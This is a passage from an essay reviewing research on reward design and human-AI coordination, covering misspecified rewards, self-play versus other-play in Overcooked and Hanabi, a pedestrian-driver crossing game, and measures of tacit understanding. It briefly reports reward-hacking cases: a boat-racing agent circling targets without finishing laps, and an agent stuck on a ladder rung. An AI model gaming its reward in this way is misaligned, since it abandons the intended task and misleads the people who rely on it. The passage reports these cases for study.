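Training on the written reward therefore selects the worst policy. Marklund and colleagues also work out how small the mistake can be. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the written rewards for the common state, the means and the end, and r₂ is larger than r₁, the agent will stay at the means whenever

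r₂ > (r₁ + ε × r₃) / (1 + ε)

Here the right-hand side is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Giving just one point for the means, a hundredth of the reward for the end, is enough to ruin the result.

The same thing could happen with the client letter. Suppose a serious complaint arrives about once every hundred working hours, and settling it is worth 100 points to the firm. A holding reply ("we are looking into this") gives the firm an hour to find out what happened but loses a little goodwill. A designer who sees that well-handled complaints begin with a holding reply might award 5 points for each such reply. The best-scoring assistant would then send the client a holding reply every hour and never settle the complaint, because settling it would mean waiting about a hundred hours for more points. A deputy would not read the instruction this way, because a deputy knows that a holding reply is meant to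 allow time to investigate.

The mistake is dangerous when the agent can't reach the end often and can linger at the means, even though lingering is bad in itself. If the assistant could send only one holding reply per complaint, the 5 points would do no harm. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state example, but they cite a well-known case from a boat-racing game. The designers wanted fast laps and rewarded the boat for hitting targets along the course, but the agent learned to circle through the same targets without finishing a lap.

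In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell offered a partial remedy by showing how to reward progress without changing which policies are best. In the example, the designer would add 5 points when the agent reaches the means and subtract them when it leaves. The points cancel over a full round, and the agent gets nothing extra for staying. But the designer must first know that something is only a means. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) addresses that problem with a guided workflow that builds the reward from objectives people name and avoids rewarding intermediate behaviour.

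Rewards learned from people's choices can contain the same mistake, because people often choose what will lead to something good later. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

### Asking people to specify a task

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested how well people without AI expertise can specify what a machine should do. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a machine stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. They specified each behaviour as both a goal and a reward. For the goal, they selected the facts that should be true at the end. For the reward, they gave points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers compared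 each goal with the correct list of facts and computed whether each reward would reproduce the behaviour in the video.

18 per cent of the goals were correct, compared with 47 per cent of the rewards. The most common error was listing an intermediate step as part of the goal. For instance, participants wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, although it had put the suitcase down by the end of the video, so no plan could achieve everything on their list. Rani and colleagues then showed five new participants videos that marked when a fact stopped being true, and 73 per cent of their goals and 67 per cent of their rewards were correct. The follow-up was small, but it suggests that much of the difficulty came from how the researchers had presented the task.

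These participants had mixed means with ends, as in the three-state example. The mistake did less harm in a reward than in a goal. But such rewards become dangerous when the agent can get stuck in a loop, which these tasks did not allow. Each task also had only six or seven facts, all shown on the screen. The participants were more likely to include too much than too little, so their errors are weak evidence about tacit understanding.

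Experts make similar mistakes. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning and gave them a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants wrote the reward as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The task translated directly into a correct reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is, but 53 per cent submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in every layout of the grid.

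One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Each number is a sensible rating of its condition. But the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 each time, because the agent risks becoming thirsty on the way to the food. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the experts chose numbers by ranking the conditions in this way, while only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate.

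These experts knew exactly what they were supposed to achieve, so the study shows that writing rewards is hard even when the goal is explicit. Most designers use trial and error. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 experts had designed their latest reward that way, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same for all eight publications whose authors described how they designed their rewards.

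Writing a good reward is difficult but not impossible, and people can often judge what they cannot specify. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses such judgements to check written rewards. A person ranks some behaviours, and the measure shows how closely the reward agrees with that ranking. If the manager ranks four drafts, there are six pairs to compare. A reward that agrees with the manager on five pairs and reverses one scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, on a scale from −1 to 1. Eleven practitioners used this measure to choose between rewards for the task with food and water. It raised their success rate at picking rewards that trained good policies by 41 per cent, although somebody still had to write the rewards.

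Language models can now do much of the reward writing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward as code, trains a policy on it, studies the result and revises the code. According to its introduction, rewards from such methods typically far surpass human-written ones. But two of its authors watched the trained policies and found that high-scoring ones often behaved strangely. Nine simulated humanoids earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

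The two raters agreed closely on whether a policy had completed its task (correlation 0.83), but less on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). Two raters are too few to settle much, but the result fits the client letter example, where it is easier to say whether a reply went out than whether it sounds right. These rewards do not refute claim 2, because they did not match people's judgements once a system had trained on them.

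### A scenic waterfall

In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) designed a contest around tasks they expected to be hard to write rewards for. The tasks take place in Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world of blocks. An agent has to find a cave; make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it; build a pen in a village and lead two animals into it; or build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything. Entrants received an English description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward. Human judges watched videos of two agents and chose the one that did better.

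A program can easily check whether an agent has poured out a bucket of water, but not whether the picture is scenic or the house suits the village. Shah and colleagues expect the same difficulty with everyday assistants. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to buy a diamond necklace, not realising that she then won't be able to pay her rent. A good assistant would tell her this before buying it, but nobody can list in advance every case in which an assistant should hesitate.

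*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the 2022 contest, which 63 teams entered. Two expert human players scored 2.43 and 2.17, the winning team scored 0.73, and an agent acting at random scored −1.35. The winners wrote ordinary code for the parts of each task they could describe and trained networks for the rest, such as recognising a cave or a good place for a fence. The organisers had picked the tasks for being hard to specify, but the winners could still write down parts of them.

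People's ability to judge the videos was also not enough to produce a good player. Two teams built their entries around learning a reward from people's comparisons. They scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the organisers' baseline, which imitated the recordings and scored −0.32. These were 2022 systems, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

Researchers still use the tasks, but they don't always use the judges. To compare methods fairly, *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) counts the waterfall task as a success if the agent places the water and ends with the waterfall in view. Anyone can check whether an agent has done this, but the rule no longer requires a scenic picture, so a view from the bottom of a pit would pass. The rule is reasonable for that comparison, but an agent trained on it would get no extra reward for finding a better view.

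### Too many, unnoticed or undecided

Some expectations go unwritten only because there are too many of them. The manager could state the ban on refunds, the rule about the colleague and a hundred others in a sentence each, but can't predict which ones will matter for the next letter. The vase is another example. Longer lists, questions from the assistant and knowledge of ordinary norms all help, so claim 2 is weak here.

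Claim 2 is much stronger for expectations that people don't know they have, such as those that make up the manager's style. A longer list will not capture these. People may also sincerely name a means when asked for an end, as the participants with the suitcase did. In such cases, asking people to judge examples is more useful than asking them questions.

People can only judge what they can see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters' judgements of whether a task was complete correlated strongly with the benchmark for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78) but weakly for robots assisting patients (0.36). A video does not show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm. Similarly, a manager may approve a fluent draft that gives the wrong delivery date.

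Other expectations don't exist until the work is under way. The manager may have no view on offering a discount until the client answers the first letter. A rule written or a comparison collected before then can't include that decision, because the manager hasn't made it yet. Parties to a contract often handle this by agreeing on who will decide and when, and the manager can do the same by telling the assistant to ask before offering the client anything.

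## Does maximising a known team score make a good partner?

According to claim 3, an assistant can know the team's score perfectly and still not know what to do. In the earlier example, the score is 1 if the client receives exactly one reply, and the assistant either sends the letter or leaves it in a folder for the manager to send:

| | Manager checks the folder | Manager assumes it has gone |
|---|---|---|
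| Assistant leaves it in the folder | 1 | 0 (no reply) |
| Assistant sends it | 0 (two replies) | 1 |

If the manager checks the folder with probability q, leaving the letter there earns q on average, and sending it earns 1 − q. If the assistant knows nothing about the manager's habits, its best estimate of q is one half, and both choices are worth 0.5. Raising the prize from 1 to 100 doesn't help, because both choices are then worth 50. But if the assistant learns that this manager checks the folder nine days in ten, leaving the letter there earns 0.9 and sending it earns 0.1.

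### Practising with copies

In self-play, a system practises with copies of itself. This solves the office game, but in an arbitrary way. Suppose two copies each follow the folder routine with probability p. They match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest, at 0.5, when p is one half. If the network's random starting numbers put p at 0.51, the copies match more often as p rises, so training pushes it towards 1. If p starts at 0.49, training pushes it towards 0. Either way, the copies end up with a perfect score together. But two systems trained separately settle on the same routine only half the time, so they average 0.5 with each other, the same as if they chose at random.

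Most tasks involve many such choices. If ten of them have to match, two separately trained systems will agree on all ten in about one of every thousand pairings.

Self-play nevertheless produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. Carroll, Shah and colleagues explain why with two small examples in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In the first, one player's gain is the other's loss. The program assumes its opponent will reply as well as possible and picks the move that guarantees it at least 3 points. When a human opponent replies badly, the program gets 7. In the second, both players receive the same score. The program aims for the best joint result, worth 8, and relies on its partner to do the same. When the partner does something else, both get 1, the worst result available.

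In the competitive game, the program's strategy guarantees it a minimum result against any opponent, so unfamiliar play can only help it. The program has no such guarantee in a cooperative game, where the team can score poorly even if the partner makes no mistake. A manager who follows the other routine, for example, is behaving sensibly.

### Two cooks in a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this in five kitchen layouts of a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it, and each delivery earns the team 20 points. Agents trained by self-play scored very well when paired with copies of themselves, but with a simulated human partner they struggled even to match an agent that imitated people.

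The self-play agents failed because of habits that nobody had asked for. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. People used both, so an agent would wait for soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually expected everyone to move clockwise for some parts of the job and anticlockwise for others. When a person went the other way, the agent kept bumping into them until the person stepped aside.

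Carroll and colleagues kept the same score but changed the practice partner. They recorded about 16 games between people in each layout, trained a network to predict what a person would do next, and had a new agent practise with that network. They recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the network scored higher than the self-play agents in three layouts and about as well as the best of them in the other two. It and its human partner sometimes outscored pairs of people.

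The difference was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the simulated partner could not do. In the simulations, the agent that practised with the human model also beat the one that only imitated people, so the best results came from maximising the score with a realistic partner. This supports claim 3, because the self-play agents lacked information about people, but it gives no reason to abandon reward.

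The team score can also fail to reflect what a particular person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and gathers only tomatoes, although tomato soup takes many extra moves. An agent trained with partners that only made onion soup spoils this player's plan. The problem is that the score leaves out something the player cares about, not that a convention is missing, so the example belongs with claim 2 or claim 4.

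### Shuffling the labels

Developers often have no recordings of the people their system will meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a way to prepare an agent for strangers without such recordings. In their simplest example, two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Self-play always settles on one of the nine, because two copies of an agent can learn to agree on it. But a stranger who also wants a full point could pick any of the nine, so aiming for one scores only 1/9 of a point on average, or about 0.11. The tenth lever is a better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that both players can single out.

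Other-play finds this answer by changing the training objective. In self-play, the agent is trained to find the policy that scores best with a copy of itself. Other-play randomly relabels the copy's world and trains the agent to find the policy that scores best on average across the relabellings. The relabelling can only swap things that are interchangeable under the rules. It can turn lever 3 into lever 7, so "always pull lever 3" stops working as an agreement, but it cannot turn a lever with a reward of 1 into the one with a reward of 0.9.

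Other-play would not help the assistant choose between sending the letter and using the folder. The two routines score the same, so no policy can average more than 0.5 when the shuffle can swap them. Other-play would help if there were a slower but distinctive third routine, such as going through each letter together on the phone. If that routine were worth 0.9, other-play would choose it.

People often do better than this because labels mean something to them, as "heads" did to most people in Schelling's coin experiment. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave out such shared associations.

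They then tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards facing outwards, and so sees the partner's cards but not their own. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. Each card in a stack earns a point, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

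Hints are scarce in Hanabi, so good players infer more from them than they literally state. Self-play agents invent codes to pass this extra information. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner took it to mean "play your second card". The rules treat all colours alike, so other-play shuffles the colours between partners during training, and any code that relies on a particular colour fails.

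Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method and paired them up. Some also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable, which encouraged them to rely on facts about the cards:

| Training | Score with itself | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, predicting cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, predicting cards | 24.06 | 22.07 |

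The scores in the middle column barely differ, so a developer who saw only those could not tell which agents could play with a stranger. Other-play did not remove every private code. For one agent, a hint about any colour meant "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours leaves that code intact.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85 per cent of games. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so its score with other agents was a poor guide to its score with people.

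Modelling a person also helped in Hanabi. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes an agent built for a contest at a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. The agent rated each move on 12 factors, such as the chance that a card was playable. Kantack first set the weights on these factors to imitate 376 of Kantack's own decisions, and the agent matched 64 per cent of them. A second version then adjusted its weights to score as highly as possible when playing with the first. The second version averaged 16.5 with 21 people it had never played with. Pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website average about 17, although they may be more experienced than the people in either test.

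### Meeting strangers

Researchers have since tried to prepare agents for a wider range of partners. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents learn which changes leave the achievable score intact, so designers no longer have to list them and the method can cover more than relabelling. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) studies the problem in language models, partly using a tiny card game with symmetrical payoffs.

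Another approach is to deliberately vary the practice partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an Overcooked agent on several conventions and tested it with people in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only agent whose average score beat the 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner, although the evidence was borderline (p = 0.045; chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in 22). The convention that plain self-play would have found was the best match in only half of the situations where conventions mattered.

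In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that training one agent on many kitchens might make it learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines that idea with varied partners. In its test, 73 people played with six agents in random order, including one trained by the 2023 method. The agent trained with varied partners in varied kitchens worked best with the participants.

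These two results come closest to refuting claim 3, because the agents trained with other agents and not with people. But the designers chose to add the variety, so neither result came from maximising a score alone. In Overcooked, an agent can also see which way its partner is walking and step aside. Claim 3 is therefore weakest where partners can watch each other and easily correct a mismatch. It is much stronger for the client's letter, where the first sign of a mismatch may be the client complaining about getting two replies.

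### Do people like the partner that scores well?

So far the measure of a good partner has been the team's score. For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues also asked people what they thought of their partners. Each of 29 people played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, without knowing which was which. The researchers expected the other-play agent to do better on both measures because it was trained to work with unfamiliar partners.

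Scores with SmartBot and the other-play agent did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and understanding. More experienced players scored higher with SmartBot, but experience was not significantly linked to score with the other-play agent. This may be because experienced players already knew how to read SmartBot's conventions, which are common among human players.

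Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, repeated the exercise with 241 people and eight types of agent, one of which played at random. Each participant played four games with one agent and four with another, and the analysis dropped the first game with each. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, which gave them a reason to care about scoring well. After playing, they rated statements such as "The bot and I have good teamwork" and "The bot is predictable", which gave a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

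Even so, the score was a poor guide to the rating. The correlation between them was 0.35, but that included an agent that played at random, which anyone would dislike as a partner. Without that agent, the correlation fell to 0.20, so differences in score accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Ten extra points in a game with a maximum score of 25 were associated with about two extra points on the teamwork rating.

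Some measures that need no human players did slightly better. The variety of an agent's actions had a correlation of 0.30 with the rating, and its average score with separately trained agents of its own type had a correlation of 0.23. Chance could have affected both figures a lot, because the first is based on only seven agents and the second, which excludes the rule-based agents, on only five.

People reacted strongly to moves that looked foolish. They could press a button when a move seemed questionable, and 43 per cent of the presses after an agent played a card concerned a card that the agent already had enough information to identify as unplayable. Siu and colleagues also estimate that ratings fall by 9 points for each percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card that it has enough information to identify as playable. But only the random agent did this more than about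 0.5 per cent of the time, so the estimate goes well beyond the data.

Hanabi removes most of what could complicate people's feelings about a partner, such as tone of voice or small talk. Even so, no measure strongly predicted people's preferences, so Siu and colleagues think a "general purpose" reward for training collaborators is unlikely to be found. They still recommend using a reward, but one that combines score with other measures. Their evidence is weaker against rewards that vary from person to person, because a reward learned from each person might explain why two people rate the same agent differently, which a fixed measure of the agent cannot do.

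The same experiment also supports the defenders of reward. Agents trained by off-belief learning were among the best-rated partners. This method uses the game score as its reward but limits what an agent may infer from its partner's actions. At the first level, the agent acts only on what the game itself reveals, so it takes a hint that a card is blue to mean only that the card is blue. At the second level, the agent assumes that its partner plays this way and chooses hints that such a partner can use. Each further level assumes a partner from the level below. Conventions can still develop, but they start from the literal meaning of a hint instead of an accident of training.

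The fourth-level agent averaged 24.2 with itself and 23.9 with separately trained agents of the same kind. Siu and colleagues concluded from the high ratings that people can prefer a trained agent to a rule-based one, a question left open in 2021. Participants also gave SmartBot and other-play comparable teamwork ratings, so the earlier clear preference for SmartBot did not reappear. High ratings still did not guarantee the best score, as an off-belief agent finished about four points behind the winner in Kantack's contest.

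Researchers have often written their own questions for such studies, which makes the results hard to compare. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two standard questionnaires and checked them on 409 people across three studies. One measures how cooperative a partner seems during a task, for example whether it made its goals clear. The other measures whether the person felt part of a team, and covers the team as a whole, the person's own contribution and the partner's.

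In one study, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the human partner's cooperativeness at 4.1, the rule-based agent's at 3.7 and the trained agent's at 2.4. The trained agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and agents trained with a single partner usually play badly with anyone else. Its low rating is therefore evidence against that way of training, not against reinforcement learning in general. The small gap between the human and the rule-based agent is more striking, particularly because the students knew whether each partner was human when they rated it.

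### Who crosses first?

A pedestrian and a driver who reach a crossing at the same time have to settle who goes first, usually within seconds and without speaking. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this into a game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. Each starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second they spend speeding up or slowing down, until the 50 are gone. Whoever crosses first gains 50. If they collide, the pedestrian ends with −150 and the driver with −100.

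If one player speeds up for a second and crosses first while the other keeps a steady speed, they finish with about 83 and 50 points, or 133 together. If both speed up for a second and one then brakes for a second, they finish with 83 and 17, or 100 together. They lose 250 points if they collide. The total is the same whichever of them gives way, so the rules don't determine who should. But each player tries to maximise their own points, not a shared score as in Overcooked or Hanabi.

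Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 games between 96 people. At 6,924 moments from those games, they replaced one player with a language model for two seconds while the other player's recorded movements continued. A network trained on the human games estimated how likely the language model was to collide or to cross first.

The five models, all small and fast, were told the rules and asked to maximise their own score. Three of them (from DeepSeek, Google and Meta) increased the risk of a collision without becoming more likely to cross first. ByteDance's Doubao increased both, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini reduced both. Telling the models to work out the other player's intentions did not bring the collision risk down to the human level. Telling them to fear collisions did, but then they gave way too often.

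To find out what people were doing better, Yang and colleagues compared the games that went well with those that went badly. They identified three norms:

- **Outcome predictability.** In good games, it soon becomes clear who will cross first. The measure is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the estimated chances that the pedestrian crosses first, the car crosses first or they collide. It is about 1.58 when all three are equally likely, and 0.57 when one has a 90 per cent chance and the others 5 per cent each.
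- **Value alignment.** One player should press ahead while the other gives way. The measure gives each player an angle, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure concern for the other, based on how far and how fast the two have moved. The angles should add up to about 90°. Two players at 30° are both racing, and two at 60° are both holding back.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player who is closer or faster usually goes first. The car also goes first more often when neither has a head start, as its driver has less to lose in a collision. Yang and colleagues measured this by who crossed first from each starting position and speed.

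They added these norms to the models' instructions, along with running values for the first two. With the norms, the DeepSeek, Google and Meta models became less likely to collide than people were, without becoming less likely to cross first.

Language models are too slow to play a six-second game live, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions and tested them with 24 new people. With the norms, the combined score was nearly four times as high as with the basic instructions, and 43 per cent higher than for pairs of people. The human players also earned more with this agent than with any other. But its combined score was only 12 per cent higher than that of the version told only to fear collisions, so that version also beat pairs of people, by about 28 per cent. Much of the advantage over people may therefore have come from crashing less.

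In games between agents, none of the networks trained to imitate people did as well as the one with the norms. The network trained only on the best human games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, probably because its training games included no recoveries from a bad start. Carroll and colleagues had instead used imitation to build a practice partner for an agent that then learned from the score.

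These results count against both sides. Knowing the rules and the score was not enough for the language models to coordinate well with people. But the players' unstated expectations were simple enough to write down, which weakens claim 2 for this task. Writing them down took thousands of recorded games, though, and the predictability measure still depends on a trained network. The game also lasts only six seconds and lets players control only their speed, so it involves far fewer unstated expectations than writing letters to a client over six years.

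Yang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train two agents, which they tested against other agents but not with people. One was rewarded for its own score. It scored fairly well but left its partners worse off, and its estimated chance of a collision settled at about 15 per cent. The other agent's reward included penalties for unpredictability and for angles that did not add up to 90°. Its collision risk fell to about 5 per cent, and it ranked first among ten agents on both its own score and the combined score.

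Reward training could therefore produce a considerate partner when the reward included the norms. But the second agent's reward also included a bonus for the two players' combined expected score and a heavier penalty for risking a collision, so the norms may not be the only cause. Yang and colleagues did not train an agent on the combined score alone, which would have tested claim 3 directly.

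## How well do AI systems pick up what people leave unsaid?

Hanabi and the crossing game both produce a score, so researchers can see when partners misread each other. There is no such score for whether a letter sounds like the manager, but researchers can ask a person and a system the same open question separately and see how close their answers are. They can also leave details out of a request and see whether the system fills them in as the person would have wanted.

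An AI system can give a wrong answer because it failed to infer something from the information it had, or because it lacked the information. Suppose the assistant writes the client a stiff, formal letter, and the manager never writes that way. If the assistant had six years of the manager's letters on file, it failed to infer the style from them. If it had only today's message, it lacked information that a new temp would also lack. Many tests of AI systems mix these two causes, but only a failure to infer shows that a system is bad at tacit understanding.

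### A beach between calm and crowded

Li and colleagues based their measure, the Tacit Understanding Index (TUX), on the party game Wavelength. One player sees a hidden target on a spectrum, such as hot to cold, and gives a clue. For a target near the hot end, the clue might be "fresh coffee". The other players guess where the target is and score by how close they get.

Li and colleagues removed the clue-giver, the target and the score. Each participant placed a marker to show where a cue fell on a spectrum, such as a beach between "calm" and "crowded", or bungee jumping between "stressful" and "thrilling". Participants received no feedback and never saw anyone else's answer. The 241 participants, all US nationals recruited online, first filled in questionnaires about their personality and how they make decisions. They then did this task for about 12 cues each. The main results use six cues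 that nearly everyone answered.

The AI participants were 200 invented people. Each began as a short profile with details such as age, home town and education. A language model then answered 45 interview questions in character about the person's life story, work, health and money, and the software stored the answers as memories. For each cue, the software retrieved the most relevant memories and passed them to the model, which wrote out its reasoning and chose a number. Four small models played all 200 characters.

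To compare a person with an agent, Li and colleagues rescale every placement to run from 0 to 1 and average the closeness over n cues:

TUX = (1/n) × Σ (1 − |hⱼ − aⱼ|)

Here hⱼ is the person's placement on cue j and aⱼ is the agent's. Take three cues, with invented placements:

| Cue | Person | Agent | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bungee jumping (stressful to thrilling) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| A large party (leave early to stay late) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
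| Beach (calm to crowded) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The average is 2.35/3, or about 0.78. An agent that put every marker in the middle would score almost as high with the same person, at 0.77. Two people who placed their markers at random, with every position equally likely, would average 0.67, so a TUX of 0.67 does not mean that an agent is two thirds of the way to understanding someone.

### Matching people with agents

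Li and colleagues expected people and agents with similar traits to place their markers in similar positions. For each person they found the agent with the closest profile on eight traits, including extraversion, cognitive empathy and narcissism, and compared its TUX with the average over all the agents:

| Model | Closest match | Average agent | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0.27 |
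| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.674 | 0.662 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.650 | 0.641 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.640 | 0.636 | 0.13 |

The effect size is the average advantage of the match divided by how much that advantage varies from person to person. If the advantage follows a bell curve, an effect size of 0.27 means that the matched agent came closer than the average agent for about 61 people in 100. The difference for Qwen3-14B is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but amounts to about 3 points on the 200-point slider. Li and colleagues treat this model as their main case, partly because it produced the largest gap, so 0.27 is the best of four results and not a typical one. Changing the model also mattered more than matching the traits. The average agents differ by up to 0.026 between models, while the largest gain from matching is 0.016.

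The matched agent had a much bigger advantage on the cues about bungee jumping, public speaking and surprise parties, where it was closer by about 15 slider points. These cues resemble items from a personality questionnaire, as does the choice between leaving a party early and staying late to meet people. Part of the result may be that people who describe themselves as outgoing also say they would stay late.

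Li and colleagues then tried to explain why TUX was higher for some pairs than for others. A single number for the overall difference in traits explained 7 per cent of the variation. Entering the eight traits separately raised this to 11 per cent, and adding five decision-making styles raised it to 12. The fullest model, which also included the person's average confidence in their placements, explained 19 per cent. Confidence was the strongest predictor, and more confident people matched less well.

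This is probably because confident people put their markers nearer the ends of the scale. An agent can be at most 0.5 from a marker in the middle, but up to 1 from a marker at the end. If the agent places bungee jumping at 0.6, someone who finds it fairly thrilling and answers 0.7 gets a closeness of 0.9, while someone who is sure it is thrilling and answers 0.95 gets 0.65, although both lean the same way as the agent.

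Confidence also describes the person, not the fit between person and agent, so it shows which people are hard for any agent to match. When confidence is left out, similarity in traits and decision-making explains 12 per cent. Even then, not every link ran in the expected direction, since people whose spontaneity differed more from an agent's matched it slightly better.

### What TUX leaves open

Li and colleagues contrast their measure with evaluations based on task success and explicit reward. But they do not compare a system trained on rewards with one trained in another way, so we cannot tell whether reward training caused the low scores. They also don't report how well people pick up these cues from each other. A close friend might score 0.9 or 0.7, and without that figure it is hard to say how far the agents fall short. The models they tested have 7 to 14 billion parameters and are far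 weaker than the systems people now use at work.

People and agents also had different instructions. Li and colleagues told people to imagine a participant who thinks much as they do, "another version of yourself", and to place the marker where they thought that person would. They told the agents to give their own answers, based on their character's experiences and values.

No agent knew anything about the person it was compared with, because Li and colleagues built the 200 characters independently of the 241 participants and matched them afterwards. Two strangers who both love bungee jumping will place it similarly on the scale without understanding each other. A good deputy who hates it might still know exactly where their manager would place it. TUX measures whether two parties happen to see things alike, which may well help them work together, but it does not test whether a system can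 learn how a particular partner sees things.

### What a community values

Online communities also have standards that newcomers must pick up. For their paper *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities, covering subjects from gaming to politics. They tested whether language models could recognise the comments that each community valued.

Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a system scores a randomly chosen comment the community valued higher than a randomly chosen one it did not. Guessing gets 0.5. Language models given written instructions reached 0.62 at best. Small language models trained further on the communities' comments reached between 0.64 and 0.71, and simpler text classifiers trained on those comments reached 0.74.

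With plain instructions, the models also missed over 80 per cent of the valued comments, but a system that sets its threshold too high will miss most good comments even if it ranks them correctly. The 0.62 does not depend on the threshold, so it shows that the ranking itself was poor.

Much of this failure seems to come from missing information. Someone who had never visited a forum would also struggle to guess which jokes its regulars enjoy, and systems trained on the regulars' choices did better. The trained classifiers still put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Some of those errors may be unavoidable, since a community's reactions are not perfectly consistent.

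Professional judgement is a similar case. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were strongly confident that one was better. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred proposal about 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model than any in the TUX study, agreed 60 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs, that figure could be off by about 10 points in either direction, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. However, the researchers' advantage came from years in the field, and a bright newcomer might also have scored about 60 per cent.

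### The same briefing as a new employee

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried to give models a fairer chance by testing them on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six leading models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about the same context as a new hire, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

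Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. In one task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart cluttered with information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple one.

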